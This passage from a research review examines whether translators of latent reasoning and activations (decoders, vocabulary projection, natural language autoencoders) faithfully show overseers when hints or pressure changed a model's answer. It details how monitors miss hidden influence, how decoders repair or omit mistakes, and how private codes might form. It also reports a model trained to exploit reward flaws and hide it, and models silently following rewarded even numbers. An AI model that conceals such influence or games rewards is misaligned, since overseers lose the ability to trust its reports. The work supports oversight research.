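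This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which trained a translator on the states of a model with a known shortcut. Some readable states are also used, as GPT-2's Coconut states on arithmetic were both readable and necessary. Before trusting a translation, an overseer can still check whether the model uses its latent states by swapping in states from a question with a different answer. If the model's answer stays the same, the translation probably does not explain it.

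Training states to hold the written steps may also make a model more responsive to the facts in the question. Jin and colleagues used a method similar to SIM-CoT's to train each latent state to predict the first token of the conclusion of the written step it replaced. Responsiveness at the end of training rose from 10% to 30%, and accuracy also rose. But when the test edited facts in the question, most of the model's originally correct answers still failed to follow the edits. Because the test edits the question, the improvement may not have come through the latent states at all.

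## Tests of what decoded text reveals

A translator that has learned to omit what its labels omit should write a solution that doesn't mention a hint, even when the hint decided the answer. Ferreira and colleagues came closest to testing this. They added a remark such as "I think the answer is 1020" to arithmetic and commonsense questions and measured how well different monitors could tell when the remark had changed a model's answer. They used four versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. One answers immediately, one reasons in words, and two reason in latent states. Of those two, one was trained with CODI and the other with SIM-CoT and its step-by-step decoder.

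### Models that learned to follow a hint

In these tests the hint always gave the correct answer, so a model whose answer matched the hint might have solved the problem itself. A monitor therefore had to work out whether the hint had changed the answer. With wrong hints, a monitor could have just checked whether the answer matched the hint, because a model rarely reaches a particular wrong answer on its own.

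At first, hints made the latent models less accurate at arithmetic. Adding the correct answer to GSM8k questions cut CODI's accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7% and SIM-CoT's from 56.1% to 29.5%. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four versions to follow hints. This raised their accuracy with a hint above 93% and changed their accuracy without one by less than 3 points. They saved copies of each model during this training so they could study both slight and heavy reliance on hints.

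When the model that reasons in words followed a hint, its written reasoning often visibly contradicted its answer. On arithmetic problems, the answer contradicted the last written step at a rate of 0.79 when the hint had changed the answer, and 0.04 otherwise. One solution ends with 16 / 20 × 100 = 80, but the model answers 60. On commonsense questions, Ferreira and colleagues counted answers that the reasoning never mentioned. The rate was 0.26 when the hint had changed the answer, and 0.07 otherwise. In one case the model explained that a comforter is usually found in a bedroom and then chose "living room". The model could usually write reasoning that suited the hinted option on these questions, because many lines of everyday reasoning sound sensible.

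Ferreira and colleagues scored monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen hint-driven case above a randomly chosen other case; guessing gives 0.5. A monitor that read the written reasoning scored 0.68 on commonsense questions. When they replaced the reasoning in the hint-driven cases with reasoning from random other questions, which forced a contradiction, the score rose to 0.82. The monitor evidently relied on mismatches between the reasoning and the answer. A translator that turned the latent states into a tidy solution ending in the hinted answer would remove that clue.

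### What the translations added

The latent models don't write out their reasoning, so Ferreira and colleagues gave the monitors translations instead. Each text monitor was a language model they had fine-tuned on labelled cases, and each received the question, the hint and the model's answer. The table gives average scores for SIM-CoT on the two kinds of question used in training and on two new datasets, SVAMP for arithmetic and SIQA for social situations. The GSM8k and ECQA scores were calculated from the reported scores on the new datasets and the reported changes.

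| What the monitor used | GSM8k | SVAMP (new) | ECQA | SIQA (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer matched the hint | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Question, hint and answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| The same, plus the decoder's text | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| The same, plus vocabulary projection | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Activations at the answer (probe) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

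A monitor could do fairly well without any information from the latent states, perhaps by judging whether a problem was too hard for the model to solve unaided. On GSM8k, the decoder's text raised the monitor's score by only 0.02, while vocabulary projection raised it by 0.08. With projection, the scores for both latent models were close to the 0.92 that a monitor achieved by reading written reasoning. On ECQA, neither method helped much.

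Probes on the activations at the answer performed best for most models and tasks. On ECQA, for example, CODI's probe scored 0.91, compared with 0.78 for a monitor given only the question, hint and answer. Because these probes use activations from the answer, their success does not show that the latent states hold the same information. Ferreira and colleagues also trained probes on the latent states alone. On arithmetic, those probes mostly beat monitors given only the projected words, so some of the evidence in the states was missing from the words.

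The probes also failed when the questions changed enough. On SIQA, SIM-CoT's probe fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, and CODI's fell to 0.74. For SIM-CoT, checking whether the answer matched the hint worked as well as any trained monitor. Training on the right labels therefore did not ensure that a monitor learned to recognise hint use in general.

### Inherited omission or a weak decoder

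On commonsense questions, SIM-CoT's decoder collapsed to a single pattern. When asked where the United States keeps its strategic gold reserve, the model chose Fort Knox, but the decoder produced "People tend to go to a vacation in a house" and variations on it. The decoder produced similar text for questions about where to buy fish and where to find a snake on a mountain.

The decoder seems more likely to have collapsed because it got almost nothing from its input than because the labels taught it to omit the hint. A decoder that had learned to omit the hint would still write a sensible account of gold and Fort Knox. A decoder that gets almost nothing from its input can lower its loss only by learning which texts are common in the labels, so it writes some stock sentence whatever the question. The decoder had far less to learn from on ECQA, which has about 7,600 training examples, compared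 with 385,600 for arithmetic. But the states themselves may have held little. Vocabulary projection on ECQA gave mostly fragments such as "h" and "b" for SIM-CoT, and words such as "typically" for CODI. Ferreira and colleagues point out that, in earlier studies, removing latent states did not lower accuracy on question answering.

The arithmetic result is better evidence of omission. Vocabulary projection helped the monitor more than the decoder did, so the latent states contained evidence of hint use that the decoder's text left out. The decoder's loss was also still applied while the model learned to follow hints, and 80% of the arithmetic examples in that training contained one. The labels were probably still the dataset's equations, which have no place to mention a hint. If so, the decoder was learning to translate states influenced by a hint into text that couldn't mention it.

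Even so, a weak decoder could explain much of the difference. In one problem, James delivers 600 newspapers, 198 to District A and 209 to District C, and the model has to find how many go to District B. The model gave the correct answer, 193, which was also the hinted one. The decoded steps included 1980 − 198 = 1710 and 198 + 100 = 278, and none contained 193. A decoder that had only learned to write the usual solution would have done better. The comparison also favours projection, because the monitor received ten words per latent state from projection and only one equation from the decoder.

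All these results come from one small model and one kind of hint, which Ferreira and colleagues had trained the model to follow. Reliance on hints that develops without such training might leave different traces.

### Decoded solutions that beat the model's own answers

A decoder can also make the reasoning look better than it was. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) introduced FLaRe, a system whose decoded solutions are correct more often than the model's answers.

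FLaRe starts with an autoencoder, a pair of models that compress data and then restore it. The encoder turns a written solution $r$ into a code $z$ made of eight vectors, and the decoder learns to write the solution back by minimising $-\log p(r \mid z)$. The labels at this stage are correct in an unusual sense, since each code really was made from its label. A third model then learns to produce codes when it has only the question. In training, Ouali and colleagues mix a code $\bar{z}$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

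$$z_t = (1 - t)\,\epsilon + t\,\bar{z}$$

The mixture goes from pure noise at $t = 0$ to the finished code at $t = 1$. The model learns the direction from the noise to the code, $\bar{z} - \epsilon$. For a new question, it starts from noise and moves in 20 steps to a set of eight latent states, which Ouali and colleagues call a thought. It then answers from the question and the thought, without using the decoder. Nobody has true labels for the thoughts that the model produces itself.

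After the first stage of training, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 55.3% of GSM8k questions correctly, while the solutions decoded from its thoughts were correct 61.3% of the time. The decoded solution was therefore right and the model's answer wrong on at least 79 of the 1,319 test questions. A second stage raised the figures to 59.1% and 62.6%, leaving at least 46 such questions.

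The decoder can repair a faulty thought partly because Ouali and colleagues trained it to, as generated thoughts seldom match any clean code exactly. They replaced 30% of the tokens in the encoder's input with random tokens, added noise to half of the codes and erased parts of others, but always required the decoder to write the clean solution. The decoder also writes one token at a time, so the arithmetic it has learned can correct its output. After writing "3 × 10 =", for example, it is unlikely to continue with anything but 30.

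Suppose the model's latent thought for the problem about Carmen's crosswords and sudokus is close to the encoding of the usual solution, but contains a flaw that leads the model to answer 65. The decoder might still write the three correct equations and finish with 70. That text would help someone who wanted to know how close the model came to solving the problem, but it wouldn't show an overseer where 65 came from, because it would leave out the mistake.

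Giving the decoder the question seems to increase this effect. In an earlier comparison, a decoder given only the thought scored 7.0 points higher than the model's answers (55.6% to 48.6%). In a version whose decoder was also given the question, the gap was 13.5 points (59.8% to 46.3%). The two versions also had different codes, so the question may not account for all of the increase.

Ouali and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder is "more forgiving" than the model, and they think many thoughts contain the right answer but the model misreads them. That is probably true of some thoughts, but the decoded text can also omit information the model uses. When they limited the final model to one denoising step instead of 20, it answered 56.7% of questions correctly, while only 36.6% of the decoded solutions were correct. The model must have been using something in the question or the thought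 that the decoder did not put into words.

The second stage of training also relies on the decoder. For each new question, the model produces eight thoughts and the decoder turns them into solutions. Ouali and colleagues keep the solutions that end in the correct answer, encode them again, and train the model to produce the resulting codes. Because they check only the final answer, the decoder could repair a flawed thought, and the model would then learn from the code for the repaired text. Over time this may bring the thoughts closer to their translations, but it can't reveal what was wrong with the original thoughts.

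### Thoughts from a question with one number changed

Ouali and colleagues also tested whether the model's answers follow its thoughts. They changed one number in a question to make a twin with a different answer. In one pair, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the model is asked how old he will be in 3 years. The answer is 21. In the twin, Ann is 8, so the answer is 19. They ran the model on the twin, saved its thought and inserted it into a run on the original question. If the model answered 19 instead of 21, it was following the inserted thought rather than the question.

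They did this for 824 pairs. When the edit changed an intermediate result, they also checked whether the decoded text showed the twin's values. They decoded FLaRe's thoughts with its own decoder and used the top word from vocabulary projection for the other latent models. PCCoT is a relative of CODI that refines all its latent states together. They gave the model that reasons in words the correct steps for the twin instead of its own.

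| Model | Answer follows the twin | Keeps the original answer | Follows, if the model can solve both questions | Text shows the twin's values | Text shows them and answer follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.2% | 0.2% | 99.9% | – | – |
| CODI | 31.8% | 19.8% | 68.4% | 24.8% | 16.1% |
| PCCoT | 27.7% | 20.8% | 62.3% | 32.7% | 13.5% |
| Coconut | 7.3% | 29.5% | 19.2% | 44.7% | 6.4% |
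| FLaRe, first stage | 39.7% | 8.7% | 91.4% | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FLaRe, second stage | 37.3% | 15.0% | 76.1% | 81.5% | 41.8% |

In the remaining cases, the answer matched neither question. For FLaRe, this was mostly because the model could not solve the twin, so the thought it supplied was already wrong. The fairest comparison is therefore the column for pairs in which the model could solve both questions. In that column, FLaRe's answers followed the thought far more often than those of the other latent models.

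The second stage made FLaRe more accurate but less dependent on its thoughts. When Ouali and colleagues gave the model a thought from an unrelated question, its accuracy fell to 5.9% after the first stage but only to 21.6% after the second. Rewarding correct answers apparently made it rely a little more on the question.

The last two columns can be read optimistically or cautiously. When FLaRe's answer followed the twin, the decoded text showed the twin's values more than 90% of the time, compared with about 40% for CODI and PCCoT. But an overseer can see only the text, and when FLaRe's text showed the twin's values, the answer followed the twin only about half the time.

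Ouali and colleagues explain that in most of the other half, the twin's thought went wrong after the changed value. The text could still be faithful in those cases if it included the later mistake. A more direct check would be to count how often the decoded solution ends in the same wrong answer as the model. A decoder that repairs mistakes would reproduce the wrong answer less often than a faithful one.

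If the answer follows the twin, it depends on the thought, but this result doesn't show which part of the thought matters. The thought might contain the intermediate result, 16, or only Ann's new age, from which both the model and the decoder could work out the rest. If it contains only the age, the decoded steps describe a solution to the question, but not necessarily the model's actual reasoning.

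### Descriptions that need only the input

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in ordinary language models by testing two ways of turning a model's internal vectors into text. Patchscopes inserts a vector into a language model without training that model further. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about another model's vectors.

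LIT and Patchscopes were compared with an input-only baseline, in which the same language model received the original text and the question but none of the vectors. A typical task was to name the currency of a country mentioned in the text. With Llama models of 8 billion parameters, LIT and the baseline were each right 64% of the time across six such tasks, and Patchscopes was right 38% of the time. With Ministral models, the baseline scored 68% and LIT 61%. A good score on these tasks therefore requires no information from inside the model, although researchers had used them as evidence that such methods work.

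Li and colleagues then showed that text inversion could produce the answers in practice. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the vectors and had a language model answer from the reconstruction. This method did about as well as LIT at naming currencies and worse at naming athletes' sports. LIT could therefore have done most of these tasks just by reconstructing its input, though the result doesn't prove that it did.

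To find out whose knowledge the descriptions contained, the researchers trained the target model, whose vectors would be read, on facts about invented people. In the first version, people's names fitted their countries and tastes, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the facts were shuffled so that names gave no clue, this fell to 3%, and the answers fitted the original facts better than the shuffled ones the model had learned. In a third version, where the countries and foods were also invented, both methods scored zero on every task.

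They also ran the reverse test, teaching the invented facts to the translator but not to the target model. The target model's vectors should not have contained these facts, yet LIT gave the invented answers 12–45% of the time and Patchscopes 24–50%. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes gets many attempts. But a translator that recognises a name in the vectors can clearly add facts from its own training. SIM-CoT's and Heima's decoders also began as language models, so they could add arithmetic or common sense in the same way.

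The failures on invented people are less conclusive, because a model that has learned someone's favourite food may not encode it in its vectors when it processes their name. After Li and colleagues taught the translator the same invented facts as the target, a linear probe on the target's vectors did about as well as LIT, at 18–38%, so the vectors may have held little of the information.

More recently, *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) produced descriptions that could not have come from the input text alone. It used copies of one model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. Given the same text, three copies led the translator to three different answers. The translator was trained to write descriptions from which another model could rebuild the vectors, so its training did not depend on written reasoning in the way SIM-CoT's did.

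In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent text inversion by changing the training data. They split a model's chain of thought in two and had another language model write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. Training on these questions encourages the translator to use more than nearby text. But the answers still come from written reasoning, so the labels will omit any hint that the chain of thought never mentions.

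### The design of a decisive test

None of these experiments settles whether a translator of latent reasoning learns to omit what its labels omit. Ferreira and colleagues used known influences but did not alter the latent states, Ouali and colleagues altered the states but used no hints, and Li and colleagues did not study latent reasoning. A single experiment could combine their methods.

The test would begin with a latent reasoner and several kinds of hint, some correct and some wrong. Researchers would measure each hint's effect by running the question with and without it. Using the copies that Ferreira and colleagues saved, they could give the same question and hint to a copy that follows hints and one that ignores them. If the translator reported the hint's influence only for the copy that follows hints, it could not have inferred this from the text, because both copies would have received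 the same text.

They would then keep the reasoner frozen and train two translators on the same latent states, one using ordinary written solutions as labels, which omit the hint, and the other using solutions that state when the hint changed the answer. If only the second translator reported the hint's influence when tested on new questions, the first one's failure to report it would be due to its labels. If neither did, a probe could help show whether the states lacked the information or the translators were too weak to use it.

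An input-only baseline would show how much of a translator's success came from the states. Let $Y = 1$ when the hint changed the answer and $R = 1$ when the text reports that it did. Every question in the comparison contains a hint, so a useful measure is

$$G = \Pr(R = 1 \mid Y = 1) - \Pr(R = 1 \mid Y = 0)$$

A translator that said every hint it saw had changed the answer would score zero. Researchers would calculate $G$ for the translator and for the same language model trained on the same labels with only the question and hint as input. The difference between the two scores would measure what the latent states contributed. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives a general reason for this comparison: a monitor that reads activations can beat one that reads the transcript only on claims that the transcript leaves open. In this test, the question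 shows whether a hint was present but leaves open whether it changed the answer.

The test should also include false accounts that are hard to tell from the true one. Denamganaï scored accounts by how well they matched a vector, using a model trained to rebuild vectors from text. True accounts scored higher than accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against accounts that differed in a single claim, they scored higher only 60.2% of the time in 35 comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is not clearly better than chance. A translation can therefore describe the right problem and still give little help in deciding whether a hint mattered.

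Finally, researchers would move the latent states from a run with the hint into a run of the same question without it. If the answer changed to the hinted one, the states carried the hint's influence, and a translation that gave a solution without mentioning the hint would be unfaithful. If the answer stayed the same, the hint may have influenced the original answer directly from the prompt, and even a perfect translation of the latent states might not mention it.

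## Supervision from reconstructing the latent state

One way to train a translator without true labels is to score each description by how well a second model can rebuild the vector from it. The second model never sees the vector, so if its reconstruction is close, the description must have carried information about that vector. This method doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the vector means, or use a written solution as the standard.

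Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed such a system in 2023 and called it a Consistency Lens. Slava Chalnev and a group at Anthropic later built working versions independently of each other. Chalnev's version, called cycle-consistent activation oracles, reads a middle layer of Qwen3-8B. Its descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right vector from a pool of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but they often changed the details. For example, a problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob became one in which Sarah gives away marbles. On arithmetic with two-digit answers, a probe always recovered the answer's first digit from the vector, but the description contained that digit only 52% of the time.

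### From vector to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presents Anthropic's version. Like FLaRe, it uses an autoencoder, but it compresses hidden states into ordinary text. The hidden states come from one layer of a frozen target model, typically about two-thirds of the way up.

Two more copies of the target model do the translating. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with a gap in it, and the hidden state $h$ fills the gap where a word's vector would normally go. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads the description and produces a guess at the original vector, $\hat{h}(z)$. The loss is the average squared distance between the two:

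$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns by regression, with the description as input and $h$ as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, because it affects the loss only through the words it picks, and gradients cannot pass through that discrete choice. For each hidden state, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, the reconstructor turns each one into a vector, and training makes the descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

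This loss does not require the text to be readable, so a second term penalises the verbalizer for drifting from how it wrote before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between its current and earlier probabilities for each word.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report progress as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

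Here $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state. Guessing the average every time, whatever the description, scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders typically scored 0.3–0.4 at the start of reinforcement learning and 0.6–0.8 at the end.

### Claude's guesses in the warm start

This method still uses model-written labels before reinforcement learning begins. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has not been trained on inputs where a hidden state replaces a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave the verbalizer and the reconstructor a "warm start" by training them on text by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read a passage that broke off at a random point and listed the four or five features a language model would use to predict what came next. The prompt told Claude to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". The verbalizer learned to produce Claude's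 text from the hidden state at the break, and the reconstructor learned to produce the hidden state from the text.

Claude never saw the hidden state, so the verbalizer minimizes its loss at this stage by predicting what Claude would write, just as SIM-CoT's decoder does by predicting GPT-4's equations. Claude's text is also mostly about the passage. When a history of Korea broke off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the name of the dynasty had to come next, which any reader could infer from the passage.

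Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt "leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary text instead of conversations with an assistant, but did not study the effect carefully. Claude's style of short paragraphs with topic headings lasted through the rest of training.

Reinforcement learning then changes the text using a signal that does not come from Claude. Researchers outside Anthropic tested how well this corrects errors from Claude's descriptions by training autoencoders on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with Anthropic's published code. In one run, they ended each of Claude's descriptions with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to copy the sentence, and reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 rounds. In another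 run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. After 100 rounds, 9% of the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 rounds, 0.6% did. The length limit probably explains this, because words that don't help to rebuild the vector take up space that useful words could fill.

Then they told Claude to write descriptions that were false but related to the passage. The table compares that run with a normal one. Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of the verbalizer's claims were true of the passage, giving partial credit.

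| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended up almost equally good at reconstruction, although one wrote almost nothing true. In the normal run, the descriptions became less accurate as reconstruction improved.

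Part of the explanation may be that even the false descriptions usually quoted the passage's last word correctly. An autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of Claude's text, which describes the end of the passage, still reached 0.67. A false claim can also help reconstruction if it varies consistently with the passage, because the reconstructor can learn what each false claim corresponds to.

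These results are for one small model, using a fifth of the usual training documents, and Anthropic's autoencoders are more accurate. For Claude Opus 4.6, the autoencoder's claims were true 64% of the time about a passage's theme, 28% about particular people or things, and 24% about details. But explaining more variance does not mean the text is more accurate, since this autoencoder explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than the small model's autoencoder, which was right 7.6% of the time.

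In a translator of reasoning, the biases to worry about are those that help reconstruction. Training would remove a habit that doesn't help, such as praising Carthage, but the translator might still describe every calculation as an orderly solution, because the wording of the solution would help to identify the problem.

### What the reconstruction score rewards

For any description $z$, the guess with the lowest squared error is the average of all the hidden states that lead the verbalizer to write $z$:

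$$\hat{h}(z) = \mathbb{E}[h \mid z]$$

The remaining loss is the spread of those hidden states around their average. A description therefore scores well if it separates hidden states that lie far apart, regardless of what it means.

Written labels that omit a hint penalise a translator for reporting it. Reconstruction improves on this because, when the hidden state records the hint and the reconstructor can use the report, reporting the hint can only help. But the reward depends on how much of the hidden state's variance the record of the hint accounts for, not on how much the hint mattered to the answer. If the direction that records the hint accounts for 1% of the variance, reporting it can raise the score by at most 0.01, even if the hint decided every answer.

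The penalty for drifting can cancel so small a gain. Suppose the warm start leaves the verbalizer with a 1% chance of writing that the model is following a hint, and that doing so would cut the squared error on a hinted state by 0.005. Raising the chance to 99% adds a divergence of

$$0.99 \ln \frac{0.99}{0.01} + 0.01 \ln \frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 4.5$$

If the penalty has weight $\beta$, the change increases the net reward only when $4.5\beta < 0.005$, or $\beta$ is below about 0.001. Real training methods rescale the rewards, so the threshold would differ, but the penalty always favours what Claude's text made likely.

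The verbalizer can also earn much of its reward by quoting the original text, because the reconstructor is a copy of the target's lower layers and would compute nearly the same hidden state from that text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description. It explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for an autoencoder that read hidden states from the same 12 positions. That autoencoder's descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average.

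The descriptions can lose useful content as a result. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several tests over 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. All the scores rose during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at naming a technique the model might have used on a maths problem and at revealing when a book was written. One explanation they offer is that this information contributes little to reconstruction, so information that contributes more replaces it.

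Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the same point about explanations. They imagine describing a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adding that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the vector. The second explains what the state does, but replacing it with a false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only if it changed the reconstructed vector. Denamganaï's near-chance result with rivals that differed in one claim is consistent with this argument. Denamganaï suggests adding a loss term that rewards descriptions for ruling out such rivals.

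### Descriptions that go beyond the written text

Even so, the descriptions sometimes contain information missing from the model's own text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and was relying on that result. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this account.

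Bazzani and Mossing found a more systematic advantage. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the request, the model was more accurate reading descriptions of its own hidden states than reading the text itself.

Anthropic's main test concerned whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took transcripts of Opus 4.6 from 16 evaluations, had the verbalizer describe 50 randomly chosen positions in each response, and flagged a transcript if any description referred to a test. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, this method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. *Natural Language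 Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method flagged 26% of transcripts on one set of coding problems.

No one can observe directly whether the model suspected anything, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved as it should under three manipulations:

- They compared evaluations with real use, where references to testing were rarer.
- They added a direction to the hidden states that they had derived from a prompt about being tested. References to testing rose in all six evaluations they tried, and fell when they subtracted the direction.
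- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. References fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but point out that it could represent artificial wording or a benchmark's format instead of a belief about being tested. The second manipulation is harder to explain this way because the prompt stays the same, though it mainly shows that the verbalizer can read a direction that researchers added. The verbalizer is also a copy of Opus 4.6, so it could recover part of a question, recognise a well-known benchmark and write that this is a test, even if the target model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it has less opportunity to do this because it receives only one hidden state at a time.

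Editing a description can also change what the model does. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's hidden state. When the added vector was strong enough, "rabbit" no longer appeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", although the method worked only about half the time. Replacing the hidden state with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

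In a second case, the model had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and added the resulting difference vector, odd numbers became much more common. This is better evidence than the couplet that the vector carried the meaning of the text, because the edit did more than promote the word it inserted. But it is mainly evidence about the reconstructor, because one that understands English could turn "even numbers are penalized" into an effective vector even if the original description had been a lucky guess. The result was also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

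### Whether a hint changed the answer

Detecting a hint in a hidden state is easier than telling whether the hint changed the answer. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. Sometimes the square caused the model's wrong answer, and sometimes the model gave the same wrong answer without the square. A judge read the verbalizer's description and estimated whether the square had caused the answer. The judge's score improved in the first 100 rounds of training and then levelled off, and none of their changes to the method improved it.

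They suggest that the hidden states may hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found something similar in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), when they asked automated investigators to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Investigators with tools for reading hidden states, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than those that read only the transcript.

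A smaller test suggests that the descriptions omit some information that is present in the hidden states. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood ran each question on Qwen and Gemma models with and without pressure from statements such as "most people chose option (C)". On survey questions, a simple classifier could tell from the descriptions which answer the model gave, with an AUROC of at least 0.98, but it scored only 0.58–0.60 on whether the pressure had changed the answer. Probes on the same hidden states scored 0.06 to 0.28 higher than the classifier did on the descriptions. The classifier used only words and pairs of words, so it may have missed subtler phrasing.

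Sood then added a sentence to each description that correctly stated whether the user's opinion had moved the model. The true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than its opposite did, so it would have earned the verbalizer no extra reward, as the variance argument predicts. But the reconstructor had probably seen few sentences of that kind, because it learns only from text written by Claude and the verbalizer. It might have learned to use them if they had been common from the start of training.

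The descriptions can therefore omit the same things as written reasoning, though for a partly different reason. The verbalizer's labels rarely included them, and the reconstruction objective does little to make the verbalizer add them.

### False claims, private codes and added knowledge

The verbalizer also confabulates. Its description of the couplet quoted a line about painting in a white jacket, but the prompt contained no such line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant during reinforcement learning, while the quality of the writing fell.

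They tried using the reconstructor to find false claims by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much the reconstruction error grew. Deleting true claims increased the error more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, and Anthropic's researchers look for such repeated themes when they read descriptions. All these checks concern claims about the input text. Nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning this way, because the transcript does not contain the answer.

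Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a reward from Claude Opus 4.8, which compared each description with the text and with several possible continuations. The reward made the descriptions vague when applied throughout training, but applying it for only the last 50 rounds made them more accurate with little loss elsewhere. However, Opus ignored any claim it could not check, including claims about the model's internal state, so the reward added no supervision for the claims an overseer needs.

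A verbalizer and reconstructor that train together might also develop a private code, with wording that carries information human readers cannot see, but there is little sign of this so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and reconstruction became only slightly worse. Denamganaï had an unrelated model rewrite descriptions without changing their meaning, which moved the rebuilt vectors only 2.1% of the distance to the vector rebuilt from another hidden state's description.

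The warm start seems to be part of why the descriptions stay readable. In early experiments without it, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. The drift penalty also keeps the descriptions readable, but both preserve whatever biases came with Claude's text. Weakening them to remove those biases would make the descriptions more likely to become a private code.

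Finally, the verbalizer can add information from its own weights. Anthropic tested its autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward system and to hide doing so. Automated auditors had to discover the motive without seeing the training data. Anthropic reports that they succeeded 12–15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% without one. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the motive. That information helps an auditor wherever it comes from, but the result does not show that the verbalizer read the motive from the hidden states.

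### The missing test on latent reasoning

No published work appears to have applied a natural language autoencoder to a model that reasons in latent states, such as Coconut or CODI. The experiments so far have all used models that reason in words or answer directly.

The closest test used autoencoders that Anthropic had trained for open models; those for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B are available on Neuronpedia. Researchers gave the models about 900 competition maths problems, required an immediate answer, and had the verbalizer describe the hidden state just before the answer. Gemma got 45 of the 123 easiest problems right, and 16% of the descriptions for those 45 contained anything like a coherent solution. Only one of the descriptions for the 78 wrong answers did. There may have been no coherent reasoning for the verbalizer to describe when Gemma was wrong, or the verbalizer may have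 guessed the problem and written a likely solution, which is also a concern with SELR.

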